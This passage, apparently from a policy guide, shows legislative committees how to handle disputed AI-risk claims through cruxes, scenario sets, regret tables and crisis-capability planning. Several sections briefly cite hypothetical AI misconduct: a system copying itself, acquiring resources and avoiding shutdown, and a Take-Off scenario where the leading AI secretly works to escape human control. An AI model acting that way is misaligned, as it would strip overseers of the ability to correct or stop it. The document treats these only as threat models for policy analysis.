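Organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, most of which would be resolved by 2030. Participants made forecasts on 33 of them, estimating how likely each event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. This person sees a 20% chance of a reassuring development that would cut the estimate to about 6%. Without it, the estimate would rise to about 30%. A good crux must therefore be reasonably likely as well as informative, so an event that almost certainly won't happen is a poor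 one even if it would change people's minds a lot.

The two camps barely changed their estimates. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the policy response to AI just after GPT-4's release. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

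Each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the dispute. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming, and both put around a 90% chance on AI outperforming humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic not until 2450. The skeptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the concerned group was more willing to rely on. Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would have persuaded the skeptics more than such arguments.

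This was a small group, chosen because its members disagreed, and the skeptics started with such low estimates that they had little reason to expect a large change. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%. Other adversarial collaborations have changed more minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the surveyed scientists who had taken part in one reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and most of the others called it complicated.

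Two opponents are unlikely to converge after an afternoon on the same committee panel, but they may not need to agree on the size of a risk to agree on what governments should do about it. Many of the skeptics found their own low estimates worrying. One argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

Two other groups of opponents found that they disagreed less than they expected. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses humans. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which they predict that AI will bring gradual change, as electricity did. Members of both groups spent two days at a workshop that July trying to find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, but failed.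 They then listed 11 points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

The two groups began by defining "strong AGI" as systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. They also agreed on several policies, including regular independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and keeping current AI systems from controlling critical systems on their own. A legislator could support all of these without deciding which group is right about the 2030s.

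The remaining dispute is mainly over models. *AI 2027* predicts very rapid gains from automated research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI will require feedback from the real world, which would limit how fast anyone can build it. Both sides expect much the same of the next few years, so ordinary events will do little to show who is right. They have said that they are working on measures that would.

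When opponents agree, that is good evidence, but they can both be wrong. The joint statement also predicted that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are already evidence against that prediction.

### When the sides accept different evidence

All of this assumes that opponents can agree on what would count as evidence, and sometimes they can't. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the AGI debate resembles what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, in which researchers share no standards for what counts as evidence or which questions to ask. In such a field, more data may not settle anything. The two groups behind the joint statement describe their own dispute in similar terms. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the *AI 2027* side, calls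 the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

Looking harder for a crux can even make things worse. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration among consciousness researchers, points out that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern something peripheral to the theories. Some questions about AI that can be answered by 2030 could likewise be peripheral to the dispute.

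The objection is sound for some disputes, and an analyst who can't find a crux should admit it rather than invent one. But a legislature, unlike scientists, can set a standard of evidence for legal purposes. A company may not sell a new medicine until it has shown that the drug is safe and effective, whereas for most consumer goods the regulator has to show harm. Such rules determine who loses when the evidence is poor, even if the scientific debate remains unresolved, and for advanced AI the evidence may stay poor for years. Deciding who must prove what is therefore a value judgment, and legislators should make it openly in the text of the bill.

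### A template for one disputed question

One page per dispute is usually enough. This example would suit a committee considering whether to require AI companies to report how much of their research they have automated.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Once AI systems can do most AI research, will AI improve too fast for outsiders to respond? |
| Position A and who holds it | Probably yes: Kokotajlo and the other authors of *AI 2027* |
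| Best argument for A | Each generation of AI would speed up work on the next, possibly in secret |
| Position B and who holds it | Probably not: Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Best argument for B | Progress would still depend on real-world data and experience, which better technical design cannot replace |
| Evidence each side trusts | A gives weight to benchmarks of AI research tasks; B thinks that benchmarks reveal little about real work |
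| Crux | Does automating research greatly speed up progress, or does something else become the bottleneck? |
| What would settle it | Company records of how much research AI does and how fast capabilities then improve |
| What stays a value choice | How much cost and loss of commercial secrecy to impose because of a danger that one side thinks unlikely |

Each side should read and correct the entries on its own position, because people rarely recognise their own views in an opponent's summary. The crux belongs in the table only if at least one side confirms that the answer would change its mind. In this dispute, Narayanan and Kapoor come close to confirming that when they write that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In the last row, staff should describe the choice and leave it to the legislators.

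## Building a small set of scenarios

Once a committee has sorted its claims into known, uncertain and contested, and found the cruxes of the main disputes, it can start building scenarios. Known elements stay the same in every scenario, and uncertain ones vary. A contested element either becomes an axis, a scale along which the scenarios differ, or appears as two rival readings of the same scenario.

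For Wyden's bill, every scenario would start from the finding that by October 2026 AI had had no clear effect on total US employment. Nobody is sure why firms have hired fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI, so in one scenario AI is the cause and hiring keeps falling, while in another the cause was something else and hiring recovers. Economists dispute whether new jobs will replace the lost ones, which makes a good axis for the scenarios because it is a dispute about what will happen. People also disagree about what the country owes a graduate who never finds a first job. Events can't settle that, so the analyst should write one scenario and show how each side would judge it.

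Analysts can easily break the rule about known elements by turning a fact about the past into an assumption about the future. When the UK's Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios in 2023, it listed four "drivers of change with more certainty" and asked readers to assume them in the background of all five scenarios. All four were forecasts: advanced models would become more capable, a few companies would stay at or near the front, AI would make existing harms worse, and more everyday services would use machine learning. In June 2026 the office again named market concentration among its general findings, yet in one of its new scenarios many companies and countries compete at the frontier. If an analyst can write a plausible scenario without some element, that element is uncertain and should vary across the set.

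### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how officials, with help from more than 70 experts, built the 2023 set of scenarios. They began with 27 uncertainties, such as market structure and public sentiment, and grouped them into five *critical uncertainties*, factors that are very uncertain and very important to the outcome. These were AI's capability, who owns and can access it, its safety, how much people use it, and geopolitics.

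Next, the officials gave each critical uncertainty two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For safety, for example, protective measures either kept pace with AI or fell behind. The officials admitted that this was unrealistically binary, but it let them count the possibilities. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations.

They then compared every outcome with every other and dropped the combinations that were implausible or incoherent. That left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. The officials wrote full stories only at the end, when they put back the detail that the two extremes had left out.

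Each consistency check can have a large effect on the final set of scenarios. Five axes with two outcomes each produce 40 pairs of outcomes, and each pair that fails eliminates eight of the 32 combinations. Three failures can cut the list to a dozen, so one hasty judgement may remove a future that a committee needed to consider.

The vote may also have excluded useful scenarios. It dropped eight coherent futures because experts preferred others, but a dull future may be the one that matters for a particular bill. The officials deliberately left out any largely benign scenario because they wanted to test policies against hard cases. That makes sense for a stress test, but if things go badly in every scenario, regulation will tend to look wise in all of them, and the analysis won't show the drawbacks of an unnecessary rule.

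### The June 2026 set

The Government Office for Science kept the method for its 2026 set but rewrote the scenarios and added a more hopeful one for balance. The old axis for use had mixed up how widely people use AI with how that use affects jobs, so labour displacement is now a separate axis, bringing the total to six. Separating it makes sense because economists disagree about it.

Each axis runs from 1, the lowest plausible outcome for 2030, to 5, the highest, so even a 1 for adoption means widespread use. A high score for access means that many developers compete and good models are cheap. A high score for security means that AI systems mostly do what their operators intend and that misuse is less severe.

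| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scenarios follow three capability trajectories. In the first, which includes Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In Slow Burn, employers restrict what AI may do, and the damage to jobs falls mainly on junior staff, sometimes only as reduced hiring. Wyden's bill could miss that kind of damage. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best proprietary ones, which gives small firms cheap AI and criminals a powerful tool.

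In the second trajectory, progress continues and AI can do most of what a remote worker does. Under Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, firms use AI mainly to produce more, and unemployment remains stable. Under Transformation Economy, firms replace staff, only half of the displaced find new work, and unemployment reaches recession levels. The third trajectory has one scenario, Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and the leading system secretly works to escape human control.

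The set's best feature is that it pairs scenarios at the same capability level. A legislator who compares Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy can see that similar technology might produce either a boom or mass unemployment. But the two scenarios differ on the other five scores, so the legislator can't tell from the comparison which of those matters most.

The set would be better if some scenarios were worked out under rival assumptions about growth. In Transformation Economy, people who lose their wages spend less, and this cancels almost all the growth that AI would have brought. In Take-Off, unemployment is also very high, but luxury spending and an investment boom keep the economy growing fast. The office acknowledges that the effect of automation on growth is uncertain, yet it uses only one assumption in each scenario. A finance ministry would want to see tax revenue under both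 assumptions in both scenarios.

### Checking pairs instead of whole futures

The consistency checks are based on *morphological analysis*, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s. The analyst lists the factors that make up a problem and the values each can take, then eliminates combinations of values that contradict each other.

Six axes with five levels each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. At a minute per combination, an analyst would need more than six working weeks to read them all. It is faster to check which pairs of levels can occur together. Six axes form 15 pairs, and each pair of axes has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of levels, so there are 375 checks, which take about six hours at the same pace. Each pair of levels that can't occur together rules out the 5⁴ = 625 combinations that contain both, since the other four axes can take any value.

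For example, an adoption score of 1 is inconsistent with a labour displacement score of 5. The first means that AI use is concentrated in certain tasks and sectors, and that people place tight limits on what AI may do unsupervised. The second means that AI mainly substitutes for workers, replacing large numbers of them while creating few new roles. Concentrated use alone would not rule out the pair, since a few sectors could still shed many staff, and the office itself notes that uneven adoption can cause significant displacement. The limits on autonomy do rule it out, because an employer still needs the person who has to supervise the AI closely. Excluding the pair removes 625 combinations, or 4% of the total.

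The reverse pair, high adoption with low displacement, remains possible because firms may use AI everywhere to help their workers. Augmented Growth comes close to this.

The office had to correct a milder version of the same mistake. Its 2023 scenario about AI disrupting the workforce scored only 3 for use. The 2026 successor, Transformation Economy, scores 5 for adoption, because many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became widespread.

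### What the UK set leaves out

The office excludes any policy response by the UK government from its scenarios, so that officials can add a draft policy to each one and see what changes. As a result, in some scenarios unemployment rises to recession levels and ministers do nothing, though the office itself called such inaction implausible in the earlier report. The exclusion also partly explains one of the office's main findings in 2026, that AI could cause serious harm without government intervention.

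The exclusion is also incomplete. In Augmented Growth, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including the UK, have agreed on shared safety standards. The exclusion also doesn't cover other governments. In Take-Off, the leading American AI companies have merged into a public-private partnership that controls access to the best systems, so a US Senate committee using the set would be working with scenarios that already assume some of its own country's biggest decisions.

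The office also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more use of it. Although the office lists this among the limitations, the assumption has a large effect on the scores, with adoption at 4 or 5 wherever capability is 3 or higher. But the diffusion crux that Sarma and colleagues describe is a separate question from capability, and someone can expect very capable AI soon while putting the economic transformation in the 2040s or later. Health care shows how adoption could lag. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems that diagnose as accurately as humans in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use them widely.

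The 2023 set included such a future, a scenario called Unpredictable Advanced AI that scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use. In 2026 the office merged it into Take-Off, where adoption is 4. A committee working on unemployment benefits should restore it, because it would give lawmakers the most time between the first warning and the layoffs.

### The OECD's four trajectories

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They differ only in what AI can do by 2030, depending on whether progress has stalled, slowed, continued or accelerated. The scenarios avoid assumptions about adoption by leaving it off their axes.

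They describe each outcome with nine indicators, from language to robotic intelligence, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress accelerates, AI reaches 5 on seven of them by 2030 and 4 on the two that involve physical work. Each scenario also has two variants that are more speculative, such as one in which robots catch up and AI reaches 5 on all nine indicators.

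The paper gives the evidence for and against each scenario, and other analysts should do the same. One argument for acceleration is that AI has already improved some of the algorithms that developers use to build AI. One against it is that shortages of energy or computing power could hold research back however much code AI writes. A reader who finds one of these arguments weak can see which scenario becomes less plausible.

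The stalled scenario also shows that the UK set assumes further progress, since even the UK office's lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. Hobbs and colleagues allow for a future in which AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in 2025. Events in 2026 have ruled out a stall that early, but progress could still stop later.

With only one axis, a great deal depends on the assumed speed. In the accelerating scenario, the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Suppose the first takes seven months, roughly the pace for software tasks up to 2025. Then 14 doublings fit into four and a half years, and task length grows about 16,000-fold. If every doubling took seven months, it would grow about 200-fold over the same period. The accelerating calculation fits infinitely many doublings into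 70 months, so nobody should extend it far beyond 2030.

Because the four scenarios are so simple, a legislator cannot derive an unemployment rate, or anything else about society, from them. The OECD presents them as a baseline for analysing AI's potential impacts, and a committee would have to add assumptions about employers, workers and the law.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

The scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, describe much more of the world, including what governments do. CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-Off. They differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI improve quickly and whether one actor dominates its development. Each scenario has two endings.

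In Plateau, the endings diverge after one very large training run in 2027. If the new model disappoints, AI ends up as a useful everyday tool. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download, outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. Governments then ban the open publication of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Branching like this shows lawmakers which event to watch for. But it makes the scenario harder to use for testing that ban today, because the story already includes the ban as a hasty response to the attacks.

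CFG started with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. These give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded many by checking pairs and triplets of answers, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised the storylines using comments from 20 experts.

Triplets of answers need checking because three answers can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. CFG rejected futures in which one developer leads all others by at least a year, the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, and there is no international agreement on AI safety. CFG reasoned that the first two conditions are compatible only if there is an agreement, because the leader could then be an international consortium. But the second condition, read literally, also holds when the American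 developer is behind. The check therefore also removes futures in which a Chinese company leads by at least a year, which American lawmakers might want to consider.

CFG settled contested questions in passing when it made some of its other cuts. It ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China unless AI has already automated much of AI research, reasoning that governments would not otherwise treat AI as so urgent. This exclusion rests on a debatable prediction about politics rather than a contradiction in the scenario. CFG also left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. It conceded that these were plausible but considered misuse more relevant to policy. This is a serious gap for a committee deciding whether to restrict open models, because a restriction would do the most harm for the least benefit in those futures.

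The nine questions also omit job losses. CFG considered including a rise of at least five percentage points in US unemployment, but dropped it because it regarded such a rise as a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes. This resembles the UK office's assumption about adoption, and it removes the variable that matters most for Wyden's bill. To its credit, CFG published its reasons for these choices, so outsiders can dispute them.

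### Whether to attach probabilities

None of the three teams says how likely its scenarios are. The UK office treats likelihood as outside its scope, and its scenarios overlap, so percentages would fit them badly. Hobbs and colleagues think the uncertainty is too great to estimate likelihoods. CFG considered adding them but left them out because it wanted policymakers to think through each future, and the decisions that might lead to it, however likely it is.

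The OECD's scenarios overlap much less than the UK's. By a given date, progress will have followed roughly one of four courses, so their probabilities could add up to about 100%. Hobbs and colleagues also give some indication of the odds. They report that the experts they consulted expected performance in 2030 to match the two middle scenarios, though all of the experts considered a wide range plausible.

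The opposing argument is that scenarios without probabilities cannot guide spending. In an invented example, a retraining programme costs $10 billion and would save $200 billion if mass layoffs happened and nothing if they didn't. The programme is worth the money if the chance of mass layoffs is above 5%. A committee that declines to discuss probabilities still has to vote on the programme, and its vote implies a view on whether the chance is above 5%.

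This argument is right about budgets, but it doesn't require a precise probability for every scenario. The committee only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the break-even point. If one group of economists says 2% and another says 40%, they will disagree about this programme. But if the programme cost $2 billion, the break-even point would be 1% and both groups could support it. Staff should work out the break-even point before anyone argues about the odds.

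Forecasters can help estimate the probability of a well-defined event. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) describes superforecasting and prediction markets as ways to produce meaningful forecasts. These methods are poorly suited to a whole scenario because it combines many events. If each of a scenario's six scores has a 70% chance of being right, given that the ones before it were, the chance that all six are right is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Every added detail makes the scenario less likely, even as it makes the story more convincing.

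Bengio and colleagues present both forecasts and scenarios. Their chapter on AI's capabilities by 2030 summarises the OECD's four scenarios without giving odds. A few pages earlier, they report a pilot study of one specific possibility, that AI will soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

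A legislator can learn from these numbers that well-informed people take sharp acceleration seriously, that two groups of forecasters differ by more than a factor of two, and that success on month-long research projects would be a reason to worry more. The numbers are not the probability of the accelerating scenario, which involves much more than faster progress. Bengio and colleagues want institutions to act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of risks. Scenarios mostly help with severity, so institutions also need forecasts to judge likelihood. But the summary by Bengio and colleagues leaves out what the OECD's experts expected, which would have helped readers weigh the four scenarios.

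A committee can copy the arrangement with little effort. Next to each scenario, staff could print two or three forecasts of events that occur in it, with the date of each forecast, who made it, and how far the forecasters disagreed. For Transformation Economy, one forecast might be the chance that US unemployment exceeds 10% in at least one month before 2031.

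## Testing a draft rule against the scenarios

A committee with a set of scenarios can ask how its bill would do in each. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) turned this idea into a procedure called *robust decision making*. The aim is to find a *robust option*, a policy that does acceptably well in many scenarios, even if it is the best in none. The traditional approach, choosing the best policy for the most likely future, is little help when people can't agree on which future that is.

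The analyst begins with four lists:

- **Options:** what the government could do, such as requiring safety tests or leaving the law as it is.
- **Uncertainties:** factors outside its control, such as how fast AI improves.
- **Relationships:** how options and uncertainties together produce results, for example how developers would respond to a testing requirement.
- **Measures of success:** what people would judge the results by, such as harm prevented or costs to small firms.

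Separate lists also sort disputes by kind. Those over facts mostly concern the uncertainties, those over models concern the relationships, and those over values concern the measures.

The analyst then tests every option against every scenario, looks for scenarios in which the most promising option fails, and tries to fix that option. The analyst tests the revised option in the same way.

### How a pollution target failed

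Lempert and his co-authors tried the procedure on the problem of limiting pollution during the twenty-first century without holding back poor countries. They used a simple computer model of a rich North and a poor South, and judged each policy by its *regret*, which is how much worse it does in a scenario than the best policy for that scenario.

Every policy that fixed the level of effort in advance failed in at least one future. Moderate policies did too little where drastic action was needed, and aggressive ones imposed unnecessary costs where pollution was not a serious problem. One moderate policy did well in three published scenarios but failed badly after a slight change to the assumptions behind one of them. A committee that tests a draft rule against only four or five scenarios could miss a failure like this.

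The team next tried a target that barred pollution per unit of economic output from rising after 2010. The target looked robust until a computer search found the future in which it fell furthest short of the best available strategy. In that future, cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and sticking to the target wrecked the South's economy. The team therefore added a safety valve, which relaxed the target whenever the annual cost exceeded 1% of a region's output.

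Even the safety valve failed in some futures. In the worst one, pollution caused waves of epidemics in the South, and later governments there cared nothing about health. No available policy did well in that future, so Lempert and colleagues calculated how likely such failures would have to be before a government should choose something else. The safety valve had high regret in 51 of 2,278 futures. They found that a government should abandon it only if it thought each of those 51 futures nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which gives the 51 a combined probability of a little under one in five. People who put that probability at 1% and people who put it at 15% can therefore support the same policy.

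The model was too crude to guide real environmental policy, as its authors acknowledged, but the order of work suits a legislature because it leaves the probabilities until last, when only a few of them still matter. Committee staff can also imitate the computer's search by asking what would have to be true for their favourite option to fail badly, and adding that scenario to the set.

### A compute threshold in four scenarios

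This example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. A committee is considering a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which legal duties such as safety testing apply. It could fix the threshold in the statute, let a regulator adjust it, or wait for proof of harm before passing anything. The committee tests these options against the OECD's four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

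Staff give each option a loss in each scenario that combines harm from AI with the cost of regulation. The number in brackets is the regret.

| Option | Stall | Slow | Continue | Accelerate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in statute | 3 (3) | 4 (2) | 7 (3) | 10 (5) | 5 |
| Threshold the regulator can adjust | 4 (4) | 4 (2) | 4 (0) | 5 (0) | 4 |
| Waiting for proof of harm | 0 (0) | 2 (0) | 7 (3) | 12 (7) | 7 |

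Waiting works well if progress stalls, because there is little new harm and nobody pays for compliance. But much of the damage will happen before there is proof of it if progress accelerates. A fixed threshold is slightly cheaper to run than an adjustable one, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to build more capable systems with the same amount of computation.

The regret of waiting under acceleration is 12 minus the lowest loss in that column, 5, which gives 7. A committee that wants to limit its possible regret will choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. This rule, called *minimax regret*, comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, and here it selects the adjustable threshold. That option's regret is greatest if progress stalls, because the country will then have paid for a regulator it hardly needed.

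A senator can also use the table to rule out the fixed threshold without estimating how likely each scenario is. The average loss of the other two options is 2, 3, 5.5 and 8.5 in the four scenarios, which is lower than the fixed threshold's loss in each. So whatever probabilities the senator gives the scenarios, at least one of the other options has a lower expected loss.

To choose between those two, suppose only stall and acceleration are possible, and acceleration has probability *p*. Waiting has an expected loss of 12*p*. The adjustable threshold has an expected loss of 4(1 − *p*) + 5*p*, or 4 + *p*. Waiting is better if 12*p* is less than 4 + *p*, that is, if *p* is below 4/11, or about 36%.

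So far everyone has accepted the same losses. But one senator might give losses under acceleration half as much weight, perhaps because most of them would fall on people in other countries. For that senator, the expected loss is 6*p* from waiting and 4(1 − *p*) + 2.5*p* from the adjustable threshold, so the break-even point rises to about 53%.

The probability of acceleration, a question of fact, and the weight, a question of values, enter the calculation separately, so the committee can see which of them it is arguing about. If everyone thinks acceleration is less than 36% likely, waiting is better with either weight, and if everyone thinks it is more than 53% likely, the adjustable threshold is. In both cases the dispute over values makes no difference to the vote. Between those figures, two senators who agree on 45% but use different weights will vote differently, and a better forecast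 will help only if it moves them out of that range. If one senator says 20% and another says 60%, they disagree about the facts, and it may be worth commissioning more evidence.

### The value of keeping options open

The 36% figure is an example of break-even analysis. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, consider this and other methods for proposals that standard cost-benefit analysis handles badly. One of the others is *real options* analysis, which comes from finance. A company that buys land next to its factory gains the right to expand later without having to do so, and that right is worth something even if the company never uses it. Gibson and Tang suggest treating AI regulation the same way, as an investment that a government can later delay, expand, revise or abandon.

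If stall and acceleration are equally likely, adopting the adjustable compute threshold now has an expected loss of 4.5, and waiting for proof of harm has an expected loss of 6. A third option is to spend a year studying which future is coming and then choose. If the study gave a certain answer and the delay added no loss, the expected loss would be 2.5, the average of 0 and 5. Acting at once would be better only if the delay added more than 4 points of loss under acceleration.

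That result depends on the study producing clear evidence within the year. If the evidence is still ambiguous by then, the committee will have learned little, and a year's delay could be harmful given the recent pace of AI progress.

Opponents of early regulation make a similar argument. In *The Value of Waiting*, the American Enterprise Institute points out that regulators can hold their authority in reserve until new information arrives. This is true of an agency that already has the authority, but where no statute exists, a government that waits must then draft and pass one, which can take years. *Radical Optionality* avoids this problem by recommending that governments build up the information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later, without overregulating in the short term. One way to do this would be to set an adjustable threshold very high at first.

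*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) also models the choice of pace. In its economic model, society learns about a technology's risks over time, and the best course is to adopt it gradually at first and faster later. This depends heavily on how society learns. Slow adoption allows time to find risks that show up in laboratory tests, but it also delays learning about risks that show up only when millions of people use the technology. A committee could treat this as a crux and ask each side which harms it expects tests to miss.

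Gibson and Tang add that governments should err on the side of caution, because the harm from AI could be close to existential. This can conflict with the advice to keep options open, since a cautious government would often act before it has enough evidence. The conflict is smaller if the rule is easy to withdraw. A reporting duty that Congress can repeal carries little risk, while a ban that drives researchers abroad may have effects that repeal can't undo.

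### Policies that depend on a timeline

Sarma and colleagues apply the idea of robustness to whole areas of policy. They call some investments robust because they would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technology. Examples are technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on the timeline. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if powerful AI is coming soon, and a wait-and-see approach to workers makes sense only if it is not. Governments that adopt such policies should state which timeline they are assuming, so that they know when to reconsider.

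The division is useful for setting a budget, but it rests on argument rather than on a test of each policy in each scenario. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that, on the shortest credible timelines, many of the robust investments would not be ready in time. A committee that takes those timelines seriously should therefore ask how quickly each investment would begin to work. A government can hire 20 evaluators in a few months, but a new international forum may take years.

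They also match the timing of a policy to the kind of evidence it needs. Security rules should take effect when a system demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if no company has released it, whereas help for workers can wait for visible effects in the labour market. But the funding and administration for that help have to be in place beforehand, because they take years to set up. Wyden's bill fits this advice, because Congress would set up the longer benefits before anyone needed them.

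### Scenario scrutiny

A test can use a story instead of numbers. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes that anyone recommending an AI policy should write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each government and company in the story is acting on its incentives. This exercise tests one particular plan, whereas scenario planning explores many possible futures.

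One rule to test is liability, which would make AI developers pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, an American company has an AI system that speeds up its research 50-fold, but it doesn't know whether the system is safe. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The company must choose between carrying on, which may mean losing control of the system, and stopping, which means giving up its lead. The threat of a lawsuit would have little influence on that choice, though it might have prevented some risky product launches earlier in the story.

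The exercise also exposes bad analogies. Retraining has helped some workers in earlier waves of automation, but anyone who proposes it for a scenario in which AI can do nearly all mental work has to explain which jobs people would retrain for, and why AI would not soon do those too. The AI Futures Project found a mistake in its own plans this way. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, then noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it.

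Wyden's bill also falls short in two scenarios. In the UK government's Transformation Economy scenario, the bill's extended benefits would start, but many of the displaced workers who find no new job would run out of money after 52 weeks. They would need support that lasts longer than unemployment benefit. In Slow Burn, the benefits might never start, so people would need help that does not depend on having lost a job.

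How well a rule performs depends heavily on who chooses the scenario. Liability looks weak in *AI 2027* partly because events move so fast. If AI spreads gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, courts will have time to hear cases and companies to respond to the verdicts. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability may work against other dangers, such as criminal misuse, or as one part of a larger package. It also warns that people become too confident in a future once they have described it in detail.

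A bill's sponsors can usually think of a scenario in which it works. A harder test would be to have an opponent write one in which it does harm, and then ask the sponsors how they would change the bill.

### What a government could do in a crisis

A law can require companies to report a dangerous AI system, but the government then has to act on the report. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tests the abilities a government would need in an emergency, such as cutting off a system already in use. This established approach to disaster planning suits AI because officials can work out who would have the power to shut down an escaped model without first agreeing on how likely an escape is.

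The team considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each kind, they chose three axes with two values each, giving eight combinations, and collected scenarios to cover them. For loss of control, the axes were whether few or many actors had the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. Fixing the axes in advance makes it harder to fill the set with scenarios about whatever threat is in the news. Twelve of the 15 national planning scenarios the United States used in the 2000s concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

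They then rated each capability against the scenarios by asking whether it met a need, whether a competent government could use it without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also graded each capability on two three-level scales, one for effectiveness and one for harmful side effects.

Finally, they ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. One rule counted every scenario in which a capability helped without severe side effects. Another counted only the most catastrophic scenarios and only capabilities with no substitute. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If that result holds up, a government could start preparing before deciding how much risk to accept.

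The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in just 4% of scenarios, so coordination seems to be rarely decisive, though often useful. Containing AI systems already in use met it in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

These rankings are provisional. The team did the rating itself, and rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The rules agree partly because four of the five require the same minimum level of effectiveness. Only the fifth, which requires a higher level, changes the ranking. Mengesha and colleagues gave every scenario equal weight to avoid relying on predictions, but they acknowledge that the choice of scenarios then acts as a hidden weighting. Where several scenarios fitted one combination, they chose the more severe, so the set leans towards disasters.

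They also found that some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with 11 would look well prepared on average but might still fail. This result is worth testing properly with outside experts.

### Invented scores, short lists and worst cases

The scores in such tables are made up, but people will treat them as data. Staff can reduce this danger by changing the scores and seeing how the results change. In the compute example, suppose a regulator turns out to be expensive, so that the adjustable threshold loses 6 points instead of 4 if progress stalls. Its largest regret is then 6, and the minimax regret rule favours the fixed threshold. The break-even point between waiting and the adjustable threshold rises from 36% to 46%. A committee that sees this will know it needs a better estimate of the regulator's cost.

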